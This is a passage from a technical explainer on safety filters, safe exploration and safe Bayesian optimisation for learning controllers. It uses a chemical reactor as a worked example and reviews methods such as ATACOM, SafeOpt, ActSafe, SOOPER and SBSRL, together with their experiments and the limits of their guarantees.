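| Control barrier function | The effect of the next action on the margin, and a valid barrier | Light | The margin stays positive at every measurement |
| Predictive safety filter | Predictions over many steps, and a region where the backup policy is safe | An optimisation at every step | A safe path back exists at every step |

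Five minutes per decision is ample time for the reactor's optimisation, and a predictive filter can include the coolant's delay. A walking robot that chooses an action 50 times a second has 20 milliseconds for each decision.

### Filtering during training or only in operation

If the policy learns on the real plant, the filter has to run from the first batch. A policy that learns in a simulator can do without a filter until it reaches the plant, so the training algorithm stays unchanged. But that policy has not been trained with the filter's corrections, which may lead it into situations that were rare in training, where it performs badly.

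Filtering during training avoids this mismatch, but if the learner records the good result of a corrected action under the dangerous action it proposed, it may keep proposing the dangerous action. RECREG instead gives every blocked action a value of zero, the lowest possible value in tasks without negative rewards.

Yang and colleagues combined a barrier filter during training with a penalty whenever the filter had to step in. They tested the two parts separately in a simulated task where an agent had to reach a goal in a flat area without hitting obstacles or walls. The success rates over 1,000 random layouts were as follows:

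| Training | Filter on in the test | Filter off in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Neither | – | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only a filter came to depend on it, and without the filter it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures. Adding the penalty during training largely removed this dependence. But with the filter off, a policy trained with the penalty alone did almost as well as one trained with both, and the difference of 0.8 percentage points could be due to chance. The benefit of training with the filter as well was clearer when random disturbances changed the agent's velocity. Without a filter, the policy trained with both then succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts, compared with 87.6 per cent for the policy trained with the penalty alone.

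Even the best policy failed in 7.3 per cent of layouts without the filter and in 1 per cent with it. The experiment did not include a policy trained without a filter and then run with one, so it does not measure the effect of filtering only in operation.

Yang and colleagues applied their method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They trained the policy in simulation to control 12 lower-body joints. One barrier measured the robot's distance from the nearest obstacle, and another measured the distance between its moving foot and the next stair. They ran the policy on the real robot without a filter, because noisy position estimates and limited computing power make a filter difficult to use. The robot steered around obstacles even when its operator commanded it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high. With a policy trained without the barrier, the robot caught its foot on these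 stairs and stumbled.

Yang and colleagues report demonstrations, without giving the number of hardware runs or a violation count, so the results do not establish how often the robot would collide. The barrier's guarantee also ends when the filter is off. A chemical plant has far more time than a humanoid to compute each action, so its operators should keep the filter on. They should also log how often and how strongly it corrects the policy, since frequent corrections suggest that the policy depends on the filter.

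### ATACOM and learning on a real robot

*Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called ATACOM ("Acting on the Tangent Space of the Constraint Manifold"). ATACOM reshapes the set of actions before the policy chooses one, so that every action it can choose is safe, provided that the model is accurate.

ATACOM first turns the limit into an equation by adding a *slack variable* $\mu$, the distance left before the limit. For the reactor the equation is $T - 100 + \mu = 0$, so each degree of heating uses up one degree of slack. ATACOM then permits only changes that keep the equation true, and makes the slack change more slowly as it runs out. In a simple version, a command has $\mu/\sqrt{1+\mu^2}$ of its normal effect. That would be 98 per cent at 95 °C, 45 per cent at 99.5 °C and 10 per cent at 99.9 °C. The learner can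 therefore explore at random without crossing the limit.

The proof assumes continuous control, whereas real controllers act in steps. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021), an article by ATACOM's developers, compares the problem to moving on a sphere, where a straight step along the surface ends slightly above it. These errors add up, so ATACOM includes a term that pulls the system back. More frequent control reduces the violations but cannot eliminate them.

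Liu and colleagues let an ATACOM policy learn on a real robot, whereas earlier work had run such policies on robots only after training had ended. A seven-jointed KUKA arm had to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal while staying within 21 limits on its joint angles and its distance from the table. After training in simulation, the policy scored in 87 per cent of simulated attempts but only 12 per cent of attempts on the real table, mainly because the real arm and puck moved differently from the simulated ones.

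It then trained for 3,000 episodes on the real robot, which took about 24 hours. A second robot put the puck back after each shot. Performance fell at first because the value function from the simulator was wrong for the real table. By the end the policy scored in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 30 per cent for a conventional planning method, although the planning method hit the puck harder. The team ran 100 test episodes after every 500 training episodes, and the largest violation in these tests stayed close to zero.

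This is good evidence that a robot can learn from real trials without large violations, at least when engineers know its mechanics well. However, the published violation measurements come from the test episodes, not from all 3,000 training episodes. Simulation gives a more precise rate. With an accurate model, 0.1 per cent of training episodes broke at least one limit, mainly because the controller acted only 50 times a second and did not follow its commands perfectly. The reactor's policy A has the same risk per batch, which adds up to about 31 per cent over a year. For a reactor, the size of the violations would matter as much as their number.

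Liu and colleagues also compared ATACOM with a standard barrier filter on a simulated quadrotor. ATACOM kept a larger share of training episodes safe, with and without random disturbances. It saved only about seven minutes of computing time in a five-hour training run. The team designed the limits for both methods by hand, so a better barrier could change the ranking.

### When the model is wrong

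Every filter's guarantee depends on its model. Suppose deposits weaken the reactor's cooling by a fifth, but the barrier filter still uses the old figure. At 95 °C it opens the valve to 40 per cent and predicts a rise of 1 °C, but the actual rise is 1.8 °C. If the policy keeps proposing actions that would heat the reactor, the temperature passes 100 °C after 20 minutes and settles at about 106 °C. At that temperature the valve stays only 62.5 per cent open, because the filter keeps predicting a fall that does not happen.

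The engineer could give the filter the weaker cooling figure from the start. This protects the reactor when the cooling surfaces are dirty, but when they are clean, a batch that starts below 95 °C can never rise above it. Liu and colleagues found the same trade-off in simulated air hockey by giving ATACOM wrong values for the arm's maximum speed. When the value was too low, the robot generally had fewer violations but hit the puck more slowly. When it was too high, ATACOM issued commands that the arm could not follow, and violations increased.

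A filter can avoid some of this loss by correcting its model as it runs. If the last temperature was 0.8 °C higher than predicted, it can take 0.8 °C off the next permitted rise. This works for slow changes such as the build-up of deposits, but it cannot prevent the first error after a sudden fault.

Learning the whole model from data, which the next section covers, can require very many trials before a proof applies. For RECREG's guarantee to hold with a learned model, every combination of state and action must be visited a number of times that grows with $(H/\varepsilon)^2$, where $H$ is the number of steps to look ahead and $\varepsilon$ is the risk allowed per step. For one hour of reactor operation and a risk of 0.0017 per cent, that factor alone is about 480 billion. The proof covers the worst case, so a shield might work with far less data, but without the guarantee.

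The filter's settings can also make it too cautious. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, ATACOM slowed a simulated robot so much near obstacles that it failed to reach its target in time. A gentler setting solved the problem but requires the controller to act more often. A better backup policy can also make a shield such as RECREG less cautious, because the shield allows every action from which the backup policy can recover.

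### Faulty sensors, late effects and states with no safe action

If the reactor's thermometer reads 2 °C too low, a barrier filter will let the true temperature approach 102 °C. If the maximum error is known, the engineer can lower the limit by that amount. A thermometer stuck at 85 °C is worse, because the filter then calculates a margin of 15 °C at every step and keeps permitting a rise of 3 °C. Lowering the limit by a reasonable amount would not prevent this, so the plant needs a second thermometer, or an alarm that sounds when a reading stops changing.

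Liu and colleagues measured how poor information affected a simulated robot moving among ten obstacles as fast as itself. The robot reached its target without a collision in 90 per cent of 1,000 episodes when it had the obstacles' exact velocities, 64 per cent when it estimated the velocities from noisy positions, and 34 per cent when it treated the obstacles as stationary. With only two slow obstacles, the rates were 100, 99 and 87 per cent respectively.

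Delays require a different correction. Because the coolant takes ten minutes to act, earlier valve positions determine the next two temperatures. Suppose they will raise the reactor from 95 °C to 97 °C. The filter should then start its calculation from 97 °C, where the permitted rise is 0.6 °C instead of 1 °C. Disturbances may have added another 1 °C by then, and may add 0.5 °C in the following step. To allow for both, the filter has to require a planned fall of 0.1 °C. Without the delay, it could permit a planned rise of 0.5 °C. Robots have a similar problem when the controller sets acceleration, since a fast arm cannot stop at once. ATACOM includes speed in the limit, so the arm has to slow down earlier.

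Some states have no safe action. Even with exact velocities, the robot among ten obstacles failed in 10 per cent of episodes because several obstacles closed in at once. In the reactor, a faster reaction might add 12 °C in five minutes with the valve closed. A fully open valve removes only 10 °C in that time, so the temperature would rise by at least 2 °C whatever the filter did. A standard barrier filter then has no solution. ATACOM returns the action closest to satisfying its equations, which may still break the limit. The backup policy cannot help either, because it uses the same valve.

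The remedy is to keep the system out of such states. Shields and predictive filters do this by looking further ahead, and a barrier can do it if the engineer derives $h$ from an analysis of where the valve can still stop the reaction. All of these methods need a model that includes runaway heating, the condition that plant data are least likely to cover. They must also account for everything that could go wrong outside the controller's influence. Robohub gives the example of an animal that avoids each predator in turn until the group has it surrounded. The reactor therefore still needs interlocks that work independently of the filter, such as an automatic shutdown. A later section covers these interlocks.

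## Exploring safely when the dynamics are unknown

A safety filter needs a model of what each action does, but the plant may have no reliable model of the reactor near 100 °C. The learner then has to collect the missing data on the real reactor without overheating it. This is the problem of *safe exploration*, which means trying unfamiliar actions to learn from them while staying within safety limits.

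### Why every method has to assume something

Suppose no operator has ever set the valve to 20 per cent, and results at other positions do not help predict what would happen there. The same records could then have come from a reactor in which 20 per cent is harmless or from one in which it starts a runaway reaction. No algorithm can determine from the records which reactor it controls. Trying 20 per cent would overheat the second reactor, but an algorithm that never tries it cannot learn that the position is safe in the first. In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017), Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues accept this limit and point to discontinuous systems, in which a slight change of policy can drastically change the behaviour.

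The usual approach is to assume smoothness. Suppose closing the valve by one percentage point raises a batch's peak temperature by at most 0.5 °C. A batch at 40 per cent peaked at 95 °C, and the thermometer is accurate to within 1 °C, so the true peak was at most 96 °C. Closing the valve by another eight points can add at most 4 °C, so the peak at 32 per cent would be at most 100 °C, which is safe. If a batch there peaks at 97 °C, the true peak was at most 98 °C, and the plant can go down to 28 per cent. Each measurement can show that nearby settings are safe, so the known safe region grows step by step. But if the true rate is 1 °C per point, the first step could take the reactor to 104 °C.

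Smoothness alone cannot show that the first trial is safe, because there are no measurements to extrapolate from. Methods therefore need a further assumption. Some start from a set of states or policies that engineers already know to be safe. Others assume a bound on the error of an existing model. If a simulator's error in peak temperature never exceeds 2 °C, a predicted peak of 97 °C is safe under any limit of 99 °C or more. Still others assume a backup policy that can recover from a range of conditions, so the learner only has to stay within that range.

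### Safe states with no way back

An undamaged Mars rover is still lost if it cannot climb out of a crater. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) therefore defines safety as the ability to return. The rover may follow an exploration policy only if, when its operators recall it at a random time, a return policy can bring it home with at least a chosen probability, called the safety level. The reactor can be trapped in a similar way when its temperature is still within the limit but the reaction is already too fast for a fully open valve to stop.

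Two simpler definitions of safety fail. One requires only that some way back exists. If the way back could be on the left or on the right, a route certainly exists, but the rover doesn't know which one to take. The other definition uses average dynamics. Suppose a slope is either always climbable or never climbable, with equal probability. The average model gives each attempt a 50 per cent chance, so at least one of ten attempts would almost certainly succeed. In reality, every attempt has the same outcome, so the rover has a 50 per cent chance of getting stuck permanently.

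Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a policy with the required safety level exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Their algorithm checks a stricter condition that it can compute, and so rules out some routes that are actually safe. They tested it on a digital model of 2 square kilometres of Mars for 15,000 steps, and measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain:

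| Safety level | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |
| No safety requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. Among the cautious rovers, the one with a safety level of 70 per cent learned nearly five times as much as the one at 98 per cent. The exact ratios depend on this landscape, but the stricter safety level clearly reduced how much the cautious rovers learned.

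Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, combine the return requirement with smoothness. Their rover knows where each move leads but not which slopes are too steep, so it models the height of the ground with a Gaussian process. It starts in a small area known to be safe and repeats four steps:

1. Mark as safe every state whose worst plausible measurement still meets the limit.
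2. Remove any state that lacks a safe route in or a safe route back.
3. Among the remaining states, find those where a favourable measurement would certify new ground, and choose the most uncertain one.
4. Travel there by the shortest safe path, take a measurement and update the model.

In a simulated area of Mars measuring 120 by 70 metres, this rover explored more than 80 per cent of the ground it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe moves. Without the return requirement, it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. When it checked for a way back but ignored steepness, it crossed the edge of the crater and attempted an unsafe move. Without the third step, it stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

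Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the rover never enters an unsafe state. The proof uses a confidence interval of $\sqrt{\beta_t}$ standard deviations on each side of the prediction, with

$$\beta_t = 2B + 300\,\gamma_t \ln^3(t/\delta)$$

Here $B$ limits how rough the terrain can be, and $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could supply. With $\delta$ at 5 per cent and $\gamma_t$ at only 1, the first interval would extend about 90 standard deviations each way, and the rover would hardly move. The experiment instead set $\beta_t$ to 2, which gives an interval of about 1.4 standard deviations each way and is meant to provide safety at each step rather than over the whole run. The team also had to tune the model's settings to get both safety and useful exploration. The result is good evidence for the search strategy, but it does not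 test the theorem's guarantee.

### Learning inside a region of stability

In the rover example, the result of each move was known in advance. Berkenkamp and colleagues drop that assumption and learn the dynamics. They start with an approximate physics model, a Gaussian process that models its errors, and a controller that is stable in a small region around a target state.

To decide which states the controller can recover from, they use a *Lyapunov function* $v(x)$. It is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a point in a bowl. Suppose that from every state with $v(x) \le c$, the controller always moves the system to a lower value:

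$$v\big(f(x,\pi(x))\big) < v(x)$$

The system then never leaves this region and eventually reaches the target. Because the dynamics $f$ are uncertain, the inequality must hold for the worst next state within the model's confidence interval.

For a simplified reactor whose only state is its temperature $T$, with a target of 85 °C and $v(T) = (T-85)^2$, one round of the method works as follows.

1. **Certify a region.** At 93 °C, $v$ is 64. The model predicts that the controller will bring the reactor to 90 °C, give or take 1.5 °C. In the worst case it reaches 91.5 °C, where $v$ is about 42, so 93 °C passes. At 97 °C, $v$ is 144. The prediction is 95.5 °C, give or take 2 °C, so the worst case is 97.5 °C with $v$ at about 156, and 97 °C fails. If every temperature from 75 to 95 °C passes, that range is the certified region.
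2. **Collect data inside it.** At 93 °C the learner wants to try a smaller valve opening, which the model predicts will lead to 94 °C, give or take 0.8 °C. The worst case, 94.8 °C, is still inside the region, so the learner may try it. The temperature may rise for this one step because the controller can bring it down again. Among all the permitted trials, the learner chooses the one with the most uncertain result.
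3. **Expand the region.** Suppose the new data halve the uncertainty at 97 °C to 1 °C. The worst case is now 96.5 °C, where $v$ is about 132. This is below 144, so 97 °C passes. If all the other temperatures from 73 to 97 °C pass as well, the region grows to that range.

In each round, the method also adjusts the policy to improve performance and enlarge the region. A computer can check only a finite grid of states, so the inequality must hold with an extra margin that covers the gaps between grid points. With 100 values per variable, the grid has 10,000 points to check for two variables and a trillion for six.

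Berkenkamp and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum that a motor had to keep upright. The motor was too weak to recover from a large tilt, and the starting model had too low a mass and no friction. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown considerably and still lay inside the true one. The new policy, a small neural network, performed much better than the original controller, and the pendulum never fell during learning.

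The test covered only one simulated system, with two state variables and no random disturbances. The team again set the interval by hand, at two standard deviations, so the stated confidence applies to each state separately, not to all of them together. The data collection also assumes that the learner can reach any state it selects for measurement. *ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) says that this requires a simulator, and *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) says that it requires resetting the system at every step. Operators cannot set a real reactor to 93 °C with a chosen amount of unreacted material on demand.

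### Three recent methods

Both of these newer papers, and *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assess whole policies instead of individual states. Each episode starts from a normal initial state, and its expected total cost must stay within a budget $d$. The methods don't need a grid of states, so they can handle cameras and many sensors. Their proofs all assume that the dynamics are smooth enough for the chosen kernel, with a known bound on their complexity; that the random disturbances follow a normal distribution; and that the learner starts with a safe policy or a model good enough to find one.

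ActSafe keeps a set of all the dynamics consistent with the data. It runs a policy only if the policy's expected cost stays within the budget under the worst dynamics in that set. At first it ignores the reward and runs the safe policy that visits the states where the dynamics are most uncertain, because knowing the dynamics better lets it certify more policies as safe. It then maximises the reward.

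In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe with a Gaussian process incurred no safety costs over ten learning episodes. A version that relied on the average prediction did incur them, though it reached a higher reward. For navigation from camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. This version had substantially fewer violations than earlier methods, but still had some. It also needed 200,000 steps of initial data collection during which safety did not count, which the plant could not allow on the real reactor.

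ActSafe guarantees a nearly optimal policy only after a very large number of episodes. That number grows with the sixth power of the episode's length, and for 288 valve decisions this factor alone is about 570 trillion. The bound covers the worst case, and the experiments needed far fewer episodes, so it is not useful for estimating how long learning would take at the plant.

**SOOPER**, the method of Wendl and colleagues, relies on a cautious backup policy from a simulator or old records. Before each action, it adds the amount of a safety limit already used to a pessimistic estimate of how much more would be used if the backup took over after that action. Suppose the reactor's seals have a heat limit of 10 units per batch and have used 6. The learner proposes an action after which the backup would use another 2.5 units, plus 1 unit for uncertainty in the model. The total is 9.5, so the action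 goes ahead. If the uncertainty were 2 units, the total would be 10.5 and the backup would take over.

The learner practises in its own model of the system, where an episode ends whenever the backup would step in. It then receives only the low reward that the backup would have earned, which encourages policies that don't trigger the backup. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration at the same time. SOOPER therefore has no separate exploration phase that ignores the task, and Wendl and colleagues can bound the reward lost during learning as well as at the end. If the bound's factor for the complexity of the dynamics stays constant, running a hundred times as many episodes cuts the bound on average loss per episode to a tenth.

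SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout learning in five simulated tasks whose dynamics differed from those used to train the backup policy. The team then trained it on a real remote-controlled car that had to drive around three tyres to a goal, making 60 control decisions a second. Over five runs, the car stayed within its budget while its reward rose to about twice that of the backup policy. These results do not rule out individual collisions, because the simulated costs were usually averaged over 128 episodes and the car's results were averaged over the five runs.

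**SBSRL**, the method in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoids searching for the worst plausible dynamics. It draws $M$ random examples of what the dynamics might be and accepts a policy only if its expected cost meets a slightly tightened budget in every one of them. As data arrive, the method adjusts the examples to fit. The proof needs at least one example within a distance $\zeta$ of the truth, which requires

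$$M \ge \frac{\ln\delta}{\ln\!\left(1-e^{-n\left(B^2/2+\varphi(\zeta)\right)}\right)}$$

where $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ the bound on complexity, and $\varphi(\zeta)$ a number that grows as $\zeta$ shrinks. With $B = 2$, $\varphi = 3$ and $\delta$ at 5 per cent, three variables need about 9.8 million examples and six need about 32 trillion. The paper reports that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

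SBSRL picks the policy with the highest predicted reward among the safe policies that would gather at least a minimum amount of new information. On the simulated pendulum, it approached the best policy faster than ActSafe, which spent its first three or five episodes purely on exploration.

| | ActSafe | SOOPER | SBSRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe starting point | At least one safe policy | A backup policy that is safe under all plausible dynamics | A model good enough to identify a policy that is safe with a margin |
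| Main simulated tasks | Pendulum, cart-pole, navigation by camera | Five tasks with altered dynamics, cart-pole by camera | Pendulum, cart-pole |
| Violations during learning | None with a Gaussian process; fewer than earlier methods with neural networks | Average cost within the budget | Cost within the budget in every episode |
| Hardware | None reported | Race car, five runs | Race car, three runs |

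SBSRL's car learned its first model from recordings of real drives and used neural networks, as SOOPER's did. These hardware tests are the best evidence so far that such methods can work outside simulation. But a small car does little damage when it bumps a tyre, and eight runs are too few to show that accidents are rare. The same research community at ETH Zurich produced all three methods, so independent tests would be very useful.

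### What "safe during learning" can mean

A guarantee of *zero violations* needs a firm limit on every error and disturbance. The valve calculation at the start of this section relied on such limits, but this approach makes learning slow. If the engineer can only guarantee a maximum rate of 2 °C per percentage point instead of 0.5 °C, the first step shrinks from eight points to two, and each step takes a day. None of the three recent proofs guarantees zero violations, because normally distributed disturbances have no upper limit. ActSafe's ten episodes without a violation are an observed result rather than a guarantee. In a single run, ten such episodes would be compatible with a violation rate of up to 26 per cent per episode, at 95 per cent confidence.

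The theorems for the rover and the pendulum guarantee a small probability of any violation over the whole of learning. The experiments were designed to keep the probability small at each step, which is a much weaker requirement because the risks add up. A total risk of 5 per cent over a run of 525 steps allows a risk of only about 0.01 per cent per step. For normally distributed errors, cutting the risk per step from 5 per cent to that level widens the confidence margin from 1.6 to 3.7 standard deviations, so the learner certifies fewer states as safe after each measurement.

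The three recent methods instead bound the expected cost in each episode. With a budget of 0.5 per cent per batch, the plant could expect up to one overheated batch in every 200, and the expected total keeps growing as long as learning continues. None of the three theorems provides the stronger guarantee of a cap on the total over all of learning. Even the bound for each episode holds only with probability $1-\delta$, or $1-2\delta$ for SBSRL.

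Caution can also make the best policy unreachable, because most of these methods expand outwards from what is already known to be safe. If set points between 88 and 91 °C caused dangerous foaming but 93 °C did not, a learner that started at 85 °C would never reach 93 °C. The optimality proofs for ActSafe and SBSRL therefore compare the result only with policies that the learner can reach safely. The result proved for SOOPER is stronger. Under assumptions that include a backup policy that is safe enough from every state, the learner approaches the best policy that meets the budget.

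### When the assumptions are wrong

The probability in each theorem is conditional on the model's assumptions. If the theorem allows a 1 per cent chance of a violation, and the engineer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the assumed smoothness is wrong, the total risk could be almost 11 per cent. Reducing $\delta$ to 0.1 per cent would only lower this to about 10 per cent.

*Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (2016) uses a pendulum experiment to show that a safety certificate can be wrong if the model behind it is wrong. A Lyapunov function was used to certify a region as safe, based on a pendulum model with the wrong mass and friction. The mathematics was correct, but the region included states from which the real pendulum would fall. Using a Gaussian process to learn the model's errors gave a smaller region that was safe, though this depended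 on assumptions about how smooth those errors were.

More data may not reveal a wrong assumption, because the trials come from the region the model already considers safe. If the reaction behaves smoothly up to 96 °C and then accelerates sharply, hundreds of batches below 96 °C will support an assumption of smoothness that fails at higher temperatures. Neural networks have the same weakness, because several networks trained on the same cool batches can agree on a wrong prediction for hot ones.

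Equipment wear is also a problem because the proofs assume that the dynamics are fixed. Several of the algorithms they cover never remove a state or policy from the safe set after certifying it, even if deposits have since weakened the cooling.

The engineer can limit the harm with a stopping rule that does not rely on the model. After the first overheated batch, the plant stops exploring and goes back to its old controller. If the old controller is safe, exploration then causes at most one overheated batch, however wrong the model was. The plant could also stop exploring when a temperature falls outside the predicted range, which may happen before anything overheats. The range has to be wide, because about 14 of the 288 readings in a normal batch would fall outside even an accurate 95 per cent range. Neither rule limits how severe the first overheating is, so the reactor still needs its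 independent shutdown.

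## Optimising with few trials under safety limits

Learning the reactor's dynamics may take more batches than the plant can run. Tuning only the set point by Bayesian optimisation takes far fewer, but the optimiser has to predict the peak temperature as well as the yield.

The right search method depends on when the temperature limit applies. *Constrained Bayesian optimisation* requires only the final answer to meet the limit, so some trials may break it. *Safe Bayesian optimisation* requires every trial to meet the limit. Between these two, a *failure budget* allows a fixed number of violations during the search. Stenger and colleagues use a process temperature as an example of both the constrained and the safe forms. The choice depends on the harm an overheated trial could do. It may only waste material in a small laboratory vessel behind a screen, but it may injure someone in the production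 reactor.

### When only the final answer must be safe

For the laboratory vessel, a common acquisition function multiplies the expected improvement by the *probability of feasibility*, the chance that a trial meets the limit:

$$\mathrm{EIC}(x) = \mathrm{EI}(x)\;\Phi\!\left(\frac{100-\mu_T(x)}{\sigma_T(x)}\right)$$

Here $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T$ are the mean and standard deviation that a second Gaussian process predicts for the peak temperature. The expected improvement now counts only gains over the best trial that met the limit. Multiplying the two factors assumes that the errors of the two models are independent.

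In the first reactor example, the expected improvement was 0.91 at a set point of 95 °C and 0.49 at 85 °C. Suppose the second model predicts a peak of 99 °C at the hotter setting, with a standard deviation of 3 °C, and a peak far below the limit at the cooler one. The hotter setting has a 63 per cent chance of meeting the limit, which gives it a score of 0.57. The optimiser therefore chooses it despite a 37 per cent risk of overheating. If the predicted peak were 100 °C, the score would drop to 0.46 and the optimiser would choose 85 °C. This formula is unsuitable for the production reactor because a large enough possible gain can outweigh almost any risk.

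According to Stenger and colleagues, the simple product also has the weaknesses that it needs at least one feasible trial to start from and must be modified when measurements are noisy. Acquisition functions based on information gain avoid these problems. Engineers have still used the simple product on hardware, to tune a computer-controlled milling machine and a four-legged robot.

A single score also hides the compromise from the people running the trial. An expected improvement of 1.0 with a 50 per cent chance of meeting the limits scores the same as an expected improvement of 0.5 that is certain to meet them. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Bayesian Optimization Framework for Constraint-Aware Bioprocess Development*, Stricker, Helleckes and colleagues (2026) therefore show experts the predicted performance, its uncertainty and the probability of meeting the limits separately, and let them choose.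 In a simulated cell culture with eight settings, this method did better than ordinary Bayesian optimisation when the expert had perfect knowledge of the process. Real experts know less, and Stricker and colleagues say they did not design the method to outperform ordinary Bayesian optimisation.

With a failure budget, the optimiser must also account for how many violations remain. Trials with a 37 per cent risk would use up a budget of two overheated batches after about five trials on average. Spreading the same budget over 200 batches requires an average risk of no more than 1 per cent per batch.

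### Trials that return no measurement

If the automatic shutdown stops a batch halfway, the engineers learn that the setting failed but get no final yield. Researchers call this a *crash constraint*. The same thing happens when a robot falls or an operator aborts a run.

The simplest response is to record a fixed bad score, such as a yield of zero. This can badly distort the predictions of a Gaussian process, which assumes that the yield changes smoothly. In the first reactor example, with a length scale of 5 °C, the model predicted a yield of 72.1 per cent at 85 °C. If the next batch, at 95 °C, crashes and the engineer records a zero, the predicted yield at 85 °C jumps to 91.5 per cent, although nobody has run a batch there. The model fits a steep slope between the good batch at 90 °C and the zero at 95 °C, and continues it towards cooler settings.

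Substituting a less extreme value than zero distorts the model's predictions less. Stenger and colleagues describe a method that inserts a virtual data point based on the model's own pessimistic prediction. Two standard deviations below the predicted yield at 95 °C is 64.4 per cent. Using this value instead of zero raises the predicted yield at 85 °C only to 74.2 per cent, and still makes the optimiser less likely to choose 95 °C.

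Other methods train a separate model to predict whether a trial will succeed, or combine success and score in a single model. This keeps invented scores out of the yield data, but these methods have more settings to tune and need data from both crashes and successes. All these methods reduce the number of wasted trials after the first crash, but none makes the first crash safe.

### How SafeOpt expands a safe set

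Every trial on the production reactor has to be safe. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, the best-known algorithm for this problem. SafeOpt needs at least one setting that engineers already know to be safe and a *Lipschitz constant* $L$, the fastest rate at which the safety margin can change between settings.

The original algorithm has one function, whose value must be high and must never fall below a threshold. Later versions model performance and safety separately, which suits the reactor. Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin, 100 °C minus the peak temperature at set point $x$. Each round then has five steps:

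1. For every setting, compute a lower and an upper confidence bound on the yield and on the margin.
2. Add a setting $x'$ to the safe set if some safe setting $x$ is close enough to vouch for it, that is, if $\ell_g(x) - L\,|x-x'| \ge 0$, where $\ell_g$ is the lower bound on the margin.
3. Find the candidate improvers, the safe settings whose upper bound on the yield is at least as high as the best lower bound.
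4. Find the expanders, the safe settings where a favourable result could certify new settings as safe.
5. Among the improvers and expanders, try the setting with the greatest uncertainty.

Suppose the safe set contains 80, 82 and 84 °C, with yields between 67 and 69 per cent at 80 °C, 70 and 73 per cent at 82 °C, and 69 and 75 per cent at 84 °C. 80 °C is no longer an improver, because its yield is at most 69 per cent and 82 °C yields at least 70. A large safety margin at 84 °C could certify 86 °C as safe, so 84 °C is an expander as well as an improver. If the margin at 84 °C is also the least certain, the next batch runs at that temperature.

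The search can stop when every candidate's interval is no wider than a chosen tolerance $\varepsilon$. SafeOpt then returns the safe setting with the highest lower bound on performance. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and the returned setting performs within $\varepsilon$ of the best setting the search can reach. Their bound on the number of trials grows at least as fast as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the tolerance at least quadruples the bound.

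The expanders matter because a search for high values alone may skip the edge of the safe set. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that picks the safe setting with the highest upper confidence bound. They ran 100 trials from each of 100 starting points on each of 100 random functions. The simpler rule sometimes got stuck because it never tested poor settings at the edge that would have shown better ones to be safe. SafeOpt came closer to the best reachable value on average, and both rules very rarely chose an unsafe setting.

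Like most safe-exploration methods, SafeOpt cannot cross an unsafe gap, so foaming between 88 and 91 °C would again keep it from reaching a better yield at 93 °C. Noise shrinks the reachable region slightly further, because the optimiser can estimate the margin at the edge only to within $\varepsilon$.

Data from elsewhere can provide a second starting point. Castell Blasco and Bouton (2026), in *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested this by tuning an antenna in simulated mobile networks while keeping enough users connected. In a real network, one trial may take up to a day. Their method finds the antenna whose past results on one setting, such as beam width, correlate best with those of the new antenna. It then copies ten of that antenna's data points for the setting to be tuned, such as tilt. In one example, the copied data created three separate safe regions. The plant could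 use results from a similar reactor that has already run at 93 °C. But if that reactor has stronger cooling, its data may make a setting look safe when it would overheat the plant's own reactor.

### One step with two length scales

Suppose the plant starts making a more reactive product and runs its first batch at 60 °C. The peak temperature is 80 °C, which leaves a margin of 20 °C. To keep the calculation simple, assume that the measurement has no noise. The engineer's Gaussian process for the margin has a prior mean of 0, a standard deviation of 10 and a squared-exponential kernel. If $\rho = \exp(-d^2/2\ell^2)$ is the correlation between the margins at two settings $d$ degrees apart, the prediction at the second setting is

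$$\mu = 20\rho, \qquad \sigma = 10\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$$

A popular variant of SafeOpt leaves out the Lipschitz constant and certifies any setting whose lower confidence bound is high enough. With a bound two standard deviations below the mean, the condition is

$$20\rho - 20\sqrt{1-\rho^2} \ge 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \rho^2 \ge \tfrac12 \qquad \text{and} \qquad d \le \ell\sqrt{\ln 2} \approx 0.83\,\ell$$

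The next batch may run at up to about 64.2 °C with a length scale of 5 °C, or up to 68.3 °C with a length scale of 10 °C. If the true limit is 66 °C, the longer length scale permits a batch that overheats.

The error would be hard to notice beforehand. At 66 °C, where the true margin is zero, the model with the longer length scale predicts a margin of 16.7 °C and a lower bound of 5.7 °C. Using three standard deviations instead of two would not quite correct the error, because the model would still permit 66.1 °C. With the shorter length scale, three standard deviations would limit the first step to 3.0 °C.

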